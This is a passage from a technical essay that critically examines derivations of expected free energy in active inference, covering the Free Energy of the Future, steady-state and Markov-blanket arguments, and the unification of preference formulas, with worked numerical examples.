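3. Suppose it has no prior belief that it chooses policies that minimise free energy.
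4. It will then infer that it is following some other kind of policy, and will follow it.
5. Such a creature does not minimise free energy, which contradicts step 1.

The creature must therefore start out believing that it will choose the policies with the lowest free energy.

Step 4 is stronger than step 3 justifies. A creature with no beliefs about its policies might still pick good ones out of habit, and the shivering animal with the 37-degree prior lowers its free energy without comparing policies.

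A more serious difficulty is that variational free energy depends on an observation, and the agent hasn't yet made the observations that would follow from a policy. The argument needs a quantity that the agent can compute from its forecast and that can reasonably be called "free energy". If exactly one quantity qualifies, the argument identifies it, but if several do, the argument shows at most that the agent expects to minimise one of them.

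It also matters which model the free energy comes from. Under the agent's unbiased forecast, a policy's expected surprise is the entropy of the predicted signals. In the two-signal world this is 0.693 nats for "stay" and 0.680 for "move", whichever signal the agent wants. An argument for goal-directed behaviour therefore has to start from a distribution that already includes the agent's goals.

### Policies before any observation

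Parr and Friston meet this problem in their own derivation. They include policies in the generative model and work out how probable each one should be before any observation arrives. Future observations are not yet part of that model, so the future contributes only a complexity cost:

$$Q_0(\pi) = \sigma\Big(\ln P(\pi) - \sum_\tau \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_{\tau-1}|\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s_\tau|\pi)\,\|\,P(s_\tau|s_{\tau-1},\pi)\big)\big]\Big)$$

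P(π) is a fixed prior over policies, such as a habit, and τ counts time steps. The divergence measures how much the agent's beliefs about a future state differ from its transition probabilities. An agent that knows its current state and looks one step ahead can make the divergence zero for every policy by predicting what the transition probabilities imply. Each policy then keeps its prior probability, and the formula does not contain the preference distribution C.

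Parr and Friston call the result "unsatisfying" because it leaves out the agent's knowledge that observations will arrive. They use the reductio to motivate replacing it with σ(ln P(π) − G(π)), which they write as a definition. So they put expected free energy in beforehand, as a prior over policies, rather than deriving it from the minimisation.

A modeller is free to base the prior over policies on expected free energy, G. Given that prior, the agent's final policy probabilities minimise variational free energy. But the same would be true if any other score replaced G. For example, an agent whose prior favoured policies with names early in the alphabet would also minimise variational free energy, given that prior.

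Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) use this freedom in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*. They reconstruct how active inference performs inference and selects actions, and show that it can also work with other intrinsic motivations, which are drives that do not depend on an external reward. Millidge and colleagues mention empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe, as a possibility. Parr and Friston propose a generalised free energy, which treats future outcomes as hidden variables and needs no special prior over policies.

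### The Free Energy of the Future

Millidge and colleagues set two conditions for a free energy of the future. It must be a divergence between the agent's posterior over hidden states and its generative model, so that minimising it improves inference. It must also bound the surprise of future observations because, according to the theory, every self-sustaining system must keep surprise low.

To meet these conditions, they take the formula for variational free energy, make it conditional on a policy and average it over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the Free Energy of the Future, or FEF:

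$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s|o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

In the same notation, expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s|\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big]$$

As before, the tilde marks the biased joint distribution. The Free Energy of the Future uses what the agent will believe about the hidden state after it sees the observation, as variational free energy does. Expected free energy uses what the agent believes beforehand. If we subtract G from the Free Energy of the Future, the biased distribution drops out:

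$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|\pi)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s|o,\pi)}{Q(s|\pi)}\right] = \text{information gain}$$

Expected free energy is therefore the Free Energy of the Future minus information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction" and does not follow from variational inference.

### On which side of surprise?

To check the second condition, write C(o) for the marginal of the biased distribution over observations. For each possible observation, the algebra from variational free energy applies unchanged, and averaging over the agent's predictions gives

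$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln C(o)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(s|o)\big)\big] \;\geq\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln C(o)\big]$$

The Free Energy of the Future is never below the expected surprise under the preference distribution. If the agent's posterior matches that of the biased model, the expected free energy G equals this expected surprise minus information gain, so G is never above the expected surprise.

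A minimiser wants an upper bound, because a low value then guarantees low surprise. A lower bound gives no such guarantee. Suppose the agent in the two-signal world has a third policy, "look", under which it stays where it is but reads a perfect sensor, so that each state always produces its own signal. (Strictly, the choice of sensor is then part of the hidden state.) The agent still prefers signal 1, with C = (0.8, 0.2):

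| In nats | Stay | Move | Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise under preferences | 0.916 | 0.805 | 0.916 |
| Information gain | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.223 |

"Look" has by far the lowest expected free energy, but its expected surprise is higher than that of "move". Looking may well be wise, as it is for the owl, but the agent cannot justify it by the expected surprise of its next observation.

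Whether expected free energy is above or below the expected surprise also depends on how well the agent infers. An agent that chooses "stay" and ignores its signals keeps the belief (0.5, 0.5). Its information gain is zero, its posterior is wrong by 0.020 nats on average, and its expected free energy is 0.937, above the expected surprise of 0.916. As the agent learns to interpret the signals, its expected free energy falls to 0.896 and is no longer an upper bound on the expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy is an upper bound only while the error in the posterior exceeds the information gain, which they expect to be rare after the agent has performed inference.

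Millidge and colleagues also consider the defence that an agent that keeps exploring will eventually have nothing left to learn, at which point the information gain is zero and expected free energy equals the expected surprise. They accept this as a practical reason to explore, but add that reinforcement learning researchers give the same reason for adding exploration bonuses by hand, so it doesn't show that expected free energy has a firmer theoretical basis than those bonuses.

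#### Attempts to derive it from the evidence

Other attempts to derive expected free energy start from the expected surprise. One approach repeats the derivation of the Free Energy of the Future with the agent's prior belief Q(s|π) in place of its posterior. This gives the right expression inside the expectation but averages it over the wrong distribution, in which observations and hidden states are independent. The term that should be a negative information gain then becomes a positive divergence, so the score penalises informative observations.

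The derivation could still work if observations and states were independent, but then observations would carry no information about the states. Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis gives a different proof. In Millidge and colleagues' reconstruction, it requires the agent's beliefs to be the same before and after the observation. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, which removes the term the derivations were meant to explain. Millidge and colleagues accept that equal beliefs may be defensible in continuous time, once inference has settled, but not in discrete time.

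### Does the Free Energy of the Future discourage exploration?

Millidge and colleagues make a stronger claim as well. They say that the Free Energy of the Future actively discourages exploration, so that an agent minimising it seeks reward while learning as little as possible. They base this on a decomposition into accuracy and complexity:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o|s)\big] + \text{information gain}$$

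$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \text{information gain}$$

Information gain has a plus sign in the Free Energy of the Future and a minus sign in expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues note that the remaining terms also differ, since the Free Energy of the Future has a biased likelihood and expected free energy has a biased marginal. The signs alone don't determine whether minimizing either quantity favors information gain, because changing a sensor can also alter the likelihood term.

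For a fair comparison, both quantities should use the same biased distribution. Take the one from their main argument, preferred observations multiplied by the ordinary posterior:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s|o,\pi) - \ln C(o) - \ln Q(s|o,\pi)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln C(o)\big]$$

The posteriors cancel, leaving no information term. An appendix to their paper derives the same expression for an agent with an exact posterior. The agent therefore neither seeks nor avoids information. "Stay" and "look" both score 0.916, although the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time under "stay" and is perfect under "look".

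The plus sign in the decomposition is still correct. The complexity and accuracy terms are 0.693 and 0.223 for "look", and 0.020 and 0.896 for "stay". A better sensor raises the complexity term and lowers the accuracy term by the same amount. Similarly, in ordinary perception, variational free energy contains a complexity term, but its minimum is the surprise of the observation.

Other biased distributions give other answers:

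| Biased joint distribution | Free Energy of the Future | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred signals × posterior, C(o)Q(s\|o,π) | expected surprise | expected surprise − information gain |
| Preferred signals × predicted states, C(o)Q(s\|π) | expected surprise + information gain | expected surprise |
| Likelihood × preferred states, P(o\|s)C(s) | risk over states + entropy of signals | risk over states + ambiguity |

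The columns differ by the information gain in every row, but which quantity is neutral about information, if either is, varies by row. When the biased distribution is the product of the preferred distribution over signals and the predicted distribution over states, it treats signals as unrelated to states, so anything the agent learns raises the Free Energy of the Future. That quantity is then 1.609 for "look" and 0.936 for "stay", and the claim of Millidge and colleagues holds. Expected free energy is neutral about information in this case.

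When preferences are defined over states, an agent that minimises the Free Energy of the Future avoids unpredictable signals. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the agent has no preference between sensors. A perfect sensor and one that produces pure noise each add 0.693 nats of signal entropy to the quantity being minimised, while a broken sensor stuck on signal 1 adds none, so the agent would choose the broken sensor.

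Their main objection still holds after the correction, because it requires only a free energy of the future with no built-in preference for information, and the neutral version has no such preference. The phrase "actively discourages" is accurate for some biased distributions, but not for the one they use for expected free energy.

#### What a penalty on learning does in practice

An experiment in *Deconstructing deep active inference* shows the effect of penalising a change of belief. Champion and colleagues trained neural-network agents to move a shape around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions. Only the agents that maximised reward solved the task. One agent that minimised expected free energy kept choosing "down" and became very good at predicting the result.

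Champion and colleagues trace this to the epistemic term, which pushed the agent's prediction of the next state and its later estimate of that state as close together as possible. The easiest way to keep them close was to repeat one familiar action. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while every other action had a negative expected reward. Information gain in the formula for G is supposed to reward a large change of belief, but this agent's epistemic term rewarded a small one. We can therefore learn little from this result about expected free energy in the form given here, but it shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the sign of the epistemic term. Champion and colleagues say that how to formulate the epistemic term correctly in such agents is an open question.

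#### Exploring without a bonus

An agent with no bonus for information can still have a reason to look before it acts. Suppose that after looking, it has to choose between two actions, one suited to each state. The suitable action produces signal 1 with probability 0.9, and the other produces it with probability 0.1. If the agent can base its choice on what it saw, its expected surprise on the second step is 0.362 nats. If it has to commit in advance to a fixed sequence of actions, its expected surprise on that step is 0.916 nats. Looking therefore reduces expected surprise by about 0.55 nats, but only if the agent can act on what it saw, even though it cares only about preferred signals in both cases.

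Policies in most of this literature are fixed sequences, and the formulas above score one step at a time, so neither captures this value. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration will have to model several connected time steps and the learning process itself.

### The Free Energy of the Expected Future

The replacement that Millidge and colleagues propose, the Free Energy of the Expected Future (FEEF), is the divergence of the forecast from the biased model. With preferred signals and the ordinary posterior, they decompose it as

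$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(o|s)\,\|\,C(o)\big)\big] - \text{information gain}$$

The information term is the same as in expected free energy, so they infer that the two kinds of agent will "necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour". They also point out that the new score equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, so it favours states whose signals are hard to predict. They count this as a second exploratory drive.

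Without the ambiguity term, only risk remains, which casts doubt on the claim about identical behaviour. For example, an agent might prefer two signals equally, with C = (0.5, 0.5). One policy leads to a state that emits the signals at random. Another leads with equal probability to a state that always emits the first signal or a state that always emits the second.

| In nats | One state with random signals | Even mix of two clear states |
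|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ambiguity | 0.693 | 0 |
| Free Energy of the Expected Future | 0 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.693 | 0 |

The signal identifies the agent's exact location in the clear states but gives no information about it in the random state. Expected free energy differs by 0.693 nats between the two policies, while the Free Energy of the Expected Future is the same for both. The information term favours the clear states, but each clear state alone is 0.693 nats away from the preferred mixture, which cancels the advantage. The divergence rewards a spread of predicted signals, whether the spread comes from states the agent can learn about or from noise.

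The three policies from earlier, again with C = (0.8, 0.2), give the following scores:

| In nats | Stay | Move | Look | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Energy of the Future | 0.916 | 0.805 | 0.916 | Move |
| Expected free energy | 0.896 | 0.798 | 0.223 | Look |
| Free Energy of the Expected Future | 0.223 | 0.125 | 0.223 | Move |

All three rows use the same forecasts, preferences and biased distribution. A creature that "minimises free energy in the future" might look or move, depending on which row its designer had in mind, so the missing premise in the reductio can affect what the creature does.

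#### Is it closer to variational free energy?

Millidge and colleagues argue that their replacement, the Free Energy of the Expected Future, has a stronger basis in the free energy principle, the broader theory that self-sustaining systems minimise surprise. Unlike expected free energy, the Free Energy of the Expected Future becomes variational free energy once an observation is known, with the biased model as the generative model, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning.

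But the Free Energy of the Future also reduces to variational free energy. The two differ only by the entropy of the predicted signals, which is zero when the signal is known. Agreement with variational free energy in the present therefore can't determine what the agent should minimise in the future.

The Free Energy of the Expected Future, which Millidge and colleagues propose as a replacement for expected free energy, also does worse on their own second condition. For the biased distribution in the table, the Free Energy of the Future equals the expected surprise. Expected free energy subtracts the information gain from this, while the Free Energy of the Expected Future subtracts the entire entropy of the signals, including ambiguity. It is therefore a looser lower bound on surprise than expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues defend it as a divergence between predicted and desired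 futures, which is a reasonable thing to minimise, but in doing so they give up the requirement they used against expected free energy.

They remark that the biased model may be just a density of desired states and observations. That reading does not weaken the case for the Free Energy of the Expected Future, because an agent can reduce its divergence from any distribution, even one that is not a model of anything. It does weaken the case for the Free Energy of the Future, which bounds *surprise* only if C gives the probability of observations under a model that the agent holds. If C is a list of desires written as probabilities, then −ln C(o) is a penalty, and bounding its average has no obvious connection with a principle about surprise.

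*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* generalises this contrast into two classes of objective. Evidence objectives maximise the probability of desired outcomes and correspond to ordinary reward maximisation. Divergence objectives bring expected futures close to desired ones. The paper attributes to them both information-seeking and probability matching, which means choosing each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded. The random state in the example is a reason for caution about the information-seeking claim, because noise can satisfy a divergence objective just as well.

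*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* describes active inference as variational inference with specific entropy corrections to the free energy, and other methods of planning as inference with different corrections. On this account, the corrections still need to be justified, because variational inference alone does not supply them.

### A reference that moves

The objections so far concern the score. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) question whether an agent that uses the score is doing variational inference.

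In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits its beliefs to a fixed reference, the generative model with the actual observation filled in. When the agent in the two-signal world receives signal 1 and raises its belief in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, the reference stays the same, so a lower free energy means a better belief.

Once expected free energy (G) enters the prior over policies, the reference to which the agent fits its beliefs is no longer fixed. G depends on the agent's forecast, which is one of those beliefs, so the reference changes whenever the forecast does. Gottwald and Braun argue that it is then no longer clear what the minimisation achieves. In their simulations of an agent moving around a grid, the agent could behave very differently depending on whether this dependence was taken into account.

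Most implementations ignore it. They first minimise free energy over hidden states, separately for each policy, and then minimise over policies with the forecasts held fixed. Each update is proper variational inference, but perception and action minimise different quantities. Gottwald and Braun call the separation a design choice that the mathematics doesn't require. One can treat the scheme as an approximation to a single minimisation, or give up the idea of a single free energy. The second option also weakens step 1 of the reductio, which assumes that the creature minimises the same quantity in both perception and action.

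#### Multiplying preferences into the model

Gottwald and Braun's more basic complaint is that the way active inference merges preferences with the generative model "does not follow from first principles". They explain why some merging seems necessary. An agent could sample a goal from the preference distribution C, pretend it had already observed that outcome, and infer which actions led to it. But because it would choose goals by desirability alone, it would spend much of its effort on outcomes it had almost no chance of achieving.

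One solution is to put G into the prior over policies. Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković proposed the other in 2018, which is to multiply the generative model directly by the preference distribution. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) identifies their "predicted free energy" with the Bethe free energy of such a model of the future. The Bethe approximation lets neighbouring time steps depend on each other, whereas the usual mean-field approximation treats them as independent. Gottwald and Braun consider independence too strong an assumption for tasks where the current state depends on the previous one.

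The product of model and preferences generally doesn't sum to one, so it isn't a joint distribution over states and observations. Gottwald and Braun show that it becomes part of a joint distribution if we add an imaginary yes-or-no variable for success and read C(o) as the probability of success after observation *o*. The agent then infers which policy it was probably following, given that it succeeded. This method, called control as inference, was already well known in machine learning.

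In the two-signal world, the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for "stay" and 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548 for "move". For "look" it is 0.5, the same as for "stay", so the scheme doesn't reward using the perfect sensor. This agrees with Millidge and colleagues, who treat predicted free energy as equivalent to their Free Energy of the Future and find no epistemic drive in either. The agent performs a single inference because the reference in this scheme doesn't depend on its forecast, but it no longer gets a bonus for information.

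### Routes that avoid the reductio

Modellers can use expected free energy without deriving it. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) defines it, proves that its two standard forms are equal and leaves any further derivation or motivation outside its scope. The objections do not rule this out, and Millidge and colleagues say explicitly that they do not object to expected free energy as a practical objective.

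Friston's group has also developed a justification from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) uses expected free energy to specify the path that an autonomous system is most likely to take. Related work derives it from a steady-state density, the long-run distribution over a system's states. Millidge and colleagues mention the steady-state argument only briefly, noting that it relies on another quantity, a Gibbs free energy, which also needs justifying. Their algebra is for discrete time, and they leave open whether the epistemic term has a principled source in continuous time, where the steady-state argument starts.

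## Do preferences come from the states an agent tends to occupy?

In the steady-state argument, an agent's preferences follow from physics instead of from a modeller's choice. A system that persists keeps returning to certain states. Friston and his collaborators call those states preferred and describe the return as minimising expected free energy. If they are right, the preference distribution C is a fact about the agent's long-run behaviour, and anyone could in principle measure it by watching the agent for long enough.

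### A density the system returns to

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* starts from the Langevin equation, which splits the motion of a system into a regular flow and random fluctuations. Take the animal that keeps its body near 37 degrees, and suppose that its temperature *x* drifts back at a rate proportional to its distance from 37:

$$\dot x = -k\,(x-37) + \omega$$

The fluctuations ω have variance 2Γ. They push the temperature away from 37 while the drift pulls it back. In time the two balance, and the probability of finding the animal at any given temperature stops changing. The resulting steady-state density *p*(*x*) is a bell curve centred on 37 with variance Γ/*k*. Its slope gives back the flow:

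$$-k\,(x-37) = \Gamma\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln p(x)$$

So the animal's temperature appears to climb towards more probable values. This explains little, because the density came from the motion. With more than one variable, the flow can also circulate along contours of equal probability, and a correction term keeps the density constant.

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) calls the steady-state density the agent's preferences. Friston and colleagues reason that a system's probable states are by definition characteristic of it, so they interpret log probability as value.

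Risk then measures how far the forecast is from the steady-state density. If *k* is 1 per hour and the steady-state density has a standard deviation of half a degree, an animal that starts at 35 degrees has these forecasts:

| Hours later | Expected temperature | Standard deviation | Risk, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.26 | 0.46 | 1.088 |
| 2 | 36.73 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

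The risk falls because, in any random process with fixed dynamics and no memory, the divergence from the steady state never increases. Risk in this sense also falls when a cup of tea cools to room temperature.

Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes little, and call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological". They observe that adding a boundary between a system and its surroundings still doesn't distinguish between "candle flames and concierges". They look for that difference in how noisy a system is.

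### Drawing a boundary

The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which the inside and the outside of a system interact. For the animal, the internal states might be its brain activity and the external states the weather. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as temperature receptors, and active states, such as muscles. The internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket.

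Each sensory state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues define that distribution as the belief that the internal state encodes. Because the belief is the correct posterior by definition, the divergence term in variational free energy is zero, so free energy equals surprise. The steady-state density over everything inside and outside the system serves as the generative model. This version of the argument requires that internal states and active states each outnumber sensory states, which rules out very simple objects.

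### From the density to expected free energy

Suppose the agent in the two-signal world has two policies, moving and staying. It starts each day in the same place, moves on three days out of four and stays on the fourth. Moving takes it to state 1 with probability 0.9, and staying does so with probability 0.5. In the long run it spends 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its days in state 1. Under the steady-state definition, its preferred distribution over states, P(s), is therefore (0.8, 0.2).

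Bayes' rule now ties the probability of a policy to its risk. Since Q(s|π)/P(s) equals Q(π|s)/Q(π), taking logarithms and averaging over the forecast gives

$$-\ln Q(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,P(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[-\ln Q(\pi|s)\big]$$

The last term is the uncertainty an observer would still have about the agent's policy after seeing where the agent ended up. The equation gives 0.288 = 0.037 + 0.251 for "move" and 1.386 = 0.223 + 1.163 for "stay".

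Expected free energy has ambiguity in place of that last term. Ambiguity is uncertainty about signals, not policies, so the derivation has to convert one kind of uncertainty into the other. Da Costa and colleagues do this with a weight, β, which is the average uncertainty about policies divided by the average uncertainty about signals, both given the final state. Here β is 0.479/0.673, or 0.712. They prove that the average of −ln Q(π) equals the average of risk plus β times ambiguity if and only if the system is at its steady state. Setting β to 1 gives expected free energy, while setting it to 0 leaves only risk, which gives the method engineers call KL control.

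The lemma is correct, but it concerns averages:

| In nats | Move | Stay | Average, weighted 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln Q(π) | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.562 |
| Risk + 0.712 × ambiguity | 0.516 | 0.702 | 0.562 |

The averages agree, but the figures for each policy differ widely. In the example, an agent that chooses policies by the softmax of this score does not reach its preferences, although Da Costa and colleagues say it will. It moves with probability 0.546, which puts it in state 1 on 72 per cent of its days, not 80. Changing β makes no difference, because both policies have the same ambiguity. The agent would reach 80 per cent only with a precision parameter of about 5.9, and the lemma does not give that value.

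### What low noise adds

Da Costa and colleagues take β = 1 from the physics, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* derives it. The derivation applies to what the paper calls precise particles, whose internal, sensory and active states have negligible random fluctuations. The argument for extending this assumption to living things is that noise averages out in large systems. For example, the combined activity of thousands of neurons is nearly noiseless even though each neuron is noisy.

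In the limit of no noise, what a system senses and what it does are equally uncertain, given the whole course of external events. Friston and colleagues substitute one uncertainty for the other and conclude that the expected free energy of a course of action equals −ln of its probability, so the most likely course of action has the least expected free energy. Physicists call −ln of a path's probability its *action*.

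The swap preserves the average, as in the table. To get from equal averages to equality for every path, they treat a divergence of zero as proof that two distributions are identical. That requires exp(−G) to be a normalised distribution, which equal averages don't guarantee.

In the strict limit, though, the equality does hold for each path. If the system's starting state and the whole external path are fixed, and the system has no noise of its own, then what it senses and does is fully determined. Both uncertainties are then zero, so the last term in the Bayes' rule equation vanishes and −ln Q(π) equals the risk alone. Ambiguity is also zero, as it is in a discrete model whose sensor never errs. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a companion paper from Friston's group, acknowledges that the ambiguity term is redundant when there is no sensory noise. The derivation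 is therefore best supported in the case where expected free energy lacks the ambiguity term, which is what distinguishes it from KL control.

The later account by Friston and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the 2020 account by Da Costa and colleagues. The 2020 paper associates classical systems with steady states in which the path taken can be inferred from the final state. It puts mice and people in a different class, because knowing where someone is isn't enough to infer how they got there. The later paper counts "you and me" among the precise particles, which obey classical laws. The two positions are compatible only because the 2020 paper conditions on where the system ends up, while the later one conditions on everything that happened outside the system along the way.

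#### Why applications keep ambiguity

Working models divide space and time into coarse bins instead of following the world along continuous paths, and one bin can contain many different physical conditions. The same modelled state can then produce different signals even if the underlying physics is noiseless, so the likelihood mapping is noisy and ambiguity is no longer zero.

The ambiguity term also makes many simulated agents look around. In an example from Friston and colleagues, an agent sees a small patch of a face at a time and has to decide whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, choosing each by expected free energy, and grows more confident that the face is upright. It also becomes less inclined to return to places it has just looked at. Since moving the eyes doesn't change the face, an agent that scored only its risk over faces would have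 little reason to look anywhere in particular. That is a good practical reason to keep the ambiguity term, but the term is useful here because the likelihood mapping is noisy, and the low-noise derivation assumed that noise was negligible.

### What an agent does and what it wants

The steady-state distribution in the example was an average of the agent's forecasts, weighted by how often it follows each policy. A second agent with the same sensor and options might stay three days out of four. It would be in state 1 on 60 per cent of days, so its preferred distribution would be (0.6, 0.4). The two agents differ only in their habits, so C here depends on what the agent chooses, whereas in a planning model it helps to determine those choices. Under this definition, no record of an agent's long-run behaviour could show that it regularly fails to get what it wants.

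Dropping the steady state doesn't change this. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* replaces the density over states with a density over paths, and *On Bayesian mechanics*, a 2022 overview, calls the path version the simplest and most general form of the principle. The path version suits creatures that grow up and age, such as frogs, which never become tadpoles again. But the preferred paths are still the average of the forecast paths, because in the derivation for precise particles, the "prior preferences" are the marginal of the same joint distribution that supplies the forecasts.

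Away from the steady state, an agent's forecast differs from its preference. When the animal is at 35 degrees, its forecast for the next hour diverges from its steady-state density by more than one nat. We can say that it is cold, wants to be warm, and closes the gap by shivering. Even at the steady state, a single policy can have positive risk, as "stay" does at 0.223 nats. Only the forecast averaged over policies matches the preference exactly.

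If preferences come from the states an agent tends to occupy, a gap between an animal's current state and its preferred state can only be temporary. If the animal is kept permanently in a cold room and survives, but its body temperature settles at 35°C, its steady-state density is then centred on 35°C, and so is its preference. A modeller who had centred the preference distribution C on 37°C would instead describe a cold animal that still prefers to be warm.

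### Would a chronic illness count as a preference?

One worry about equating an agent's preferences with the states it tends to occupy is that smoking and chronic fever can then count as preferred. Someone who has smoked for thirty years spends much of their life in states that involve smoking, and a patient with a chronic fever spends most of the time at 39°C.

Defenders can answer that "preference" is a technical term. For Da Costa and colleagues, it means whatever an agent is likely to work towards, or believes it is likely to work towards. Defenders can also argue that a week of fever is short compared with a life spent near 37 degrees, but this argument doesn't cover illnesses that last for decades.

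A bolder answer accepts the conclusion. Da Costa and colleagues list simulations of addiction, and others of visual neglect and hallucinations that give the agent "alternative pathological priors". In such a model, the agent's inference can be perfectly good, and the fault is in its prior. This has been a productive way to model illness, but it can't describe a smoker who smokes every day and wants to stop, because a single density over the smoker's behaviour has to represent both what the smoker does and what the smoker wants. To represent the wish to stop, the modeller needs a second distribution that the smoker's behaviour doesn't determine.

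### Is the density in the agent or only about it?

An observer can calculate the steady-state density of a cup of tea without supposing that the tea contains a copy of it. An animal might likewise have a steady-state density without containing a copy of it. Friston and colleagues repeatedly write that systems "look as if" they infer and plan, and Da Costa and colleagues say that systems at a general steady state will *appear* to behave optimally.

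The Markov blanket also doesn't determine whose preferences these are. Friston and colleagues point out that the blanket is symmetric, so one can swap the labels "internal" and "external" and describe external states as tracking internal ones. Under that description, the density expresses the preferences of the animal's surroundings as well as it expresses the animal's own.

Da Costa and colleagues respond to the charge of "teleological window-dressing" by arguing that the system's most likely paths coincide with those of a Bayesian filter, a standard algorithm for estimating hidden quantities from a stream of data. This is stronger than a loose analogy, but a match between the system's motion and an algorithm's output doesn't show whether anything inside the system stores the density. They leave that question to what they call a process theory, an experimentally testable hypothesis about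 how brains carry out the computation.

In simulations, the preferences really are inside the agent, because the modellers put them there. Friston and colleagues, for example, simulate an arm that produces something like handwriting. The agent's model contains a set of invisible points that take turns attracting its finger, their pull rising and falling like populations of predators and prey. The simulated world has no such points, only joints that obey Newton's laws. The arm moves so as to make the model's predictions come true. The goals explain the movement, and the modellers wrote them into the equations rather than deriving them from where the arm tended to be.

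### The technical critiques

Two groups have challenged the mathematics used to argue that a steady-state system performs inference. One of them, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), gives counterexamples to the central lemma of the original formulation in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, and shows that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket. The later account in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* is more explicit about its assumptions. It restricts how flows may circulate across the boundary and sets aside cases in which non-zero terms happen to cancel.

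In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) test such assumptions on simple linear systems and find that they hold only in a narrow range of cases. They also object to a step that equates the average motion of a system's internal states with the motion of their average.

In a small example, the average motion of an internal state has the opposite sign from the motion of its average. Let a sensor reading fall back towards zero at a rate equal to its size, apart from noise, and let the internal state move towards the reading at a rate equal to the gap between them. Because the internal state lags, its average for a given reading is half that reading. When the reading is 2, the internal state therefore averages 1 and rises at an average rate of 1. But the reading is falling at an average rate of 2, so the average internal state that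 corresponds to it is falling at a rate of 1. The 2022 account excludes this system because a sensor that affects the internal state without being affected in return creates a circulating flow between the two, which the account forbids. This restriction is severe, because a thermometer wired to a controller works in the same one-way fashion.

*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) acknowledges an ambiguity in how earlier papers treated the motion of the most likely state, but argues that the critics misread the relation between surprise and free energy, especially their gradients and minima. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) concedes that the critics' derivations are "largely correct" on two points and that the state-based version is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a path-based version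 will restore the principle's explanatory power. Some support for this comes from a proof that doesn't use a steady-state density. It shows that if internal and external states don't influence each other directly, their paths are independent given the path of the boundary. Deriving expected free energy from the path-based version still requires the low-noise assumption.

Discrete models do not depend on how this dispute ends. Kenny deliberately separates active inference from the free energy principle and builds it with standard approximation methods, without the continuous-state mathematics. The critiques cast doubt on the claim that physics determines what a modeller should write in C. If internal states don't encode beliefs in the way the derivation requires, the fact that the animal spends most of its life near 37 degrees is not enough reason to call the density over the states it occupies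 its own model of the world, let alone its goal.

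## Can the standard formulas for expected free energy share one set of preferences?

If physics doesn't settle what belongs in the preference distribution, the modeller has to specify it, either over observations or over hidden states. Researchers have formulas for both cases and call all of them expected free energy. In a February 2026 paper in *Neural Computation*, Champion and colleagues asked whether one definition can yield the four formulas in common use. They call this the unification problem, and neither of the definitions they tried solves it completely.

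### Four formulas under one name

As before, Q is the forecast and P(o|s) is the likelihood mapping. Let T(o, s) be the target, one joint distribution over the observations and states the agent wants, with marginals C(o) and C(s). Two of the formulas are the familiar pair that are equal whatever the agent prefers: G_obs is risk over observations plus ambiguity, and G_info is minus the information gain minus the pragmatic value (the expected log preference). The other two are

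$$G_{\text{states}}(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,C(s)\big)}_{\text{risk over states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H(P(o|s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

$$G_{\text{energy}}(\pi) = -\underbrace{H\big(Q(s|\pi)\big)}_{\text{entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s|\pi)}\big[\ln T(o,s)\big]}_{\text{expected energy}}$$

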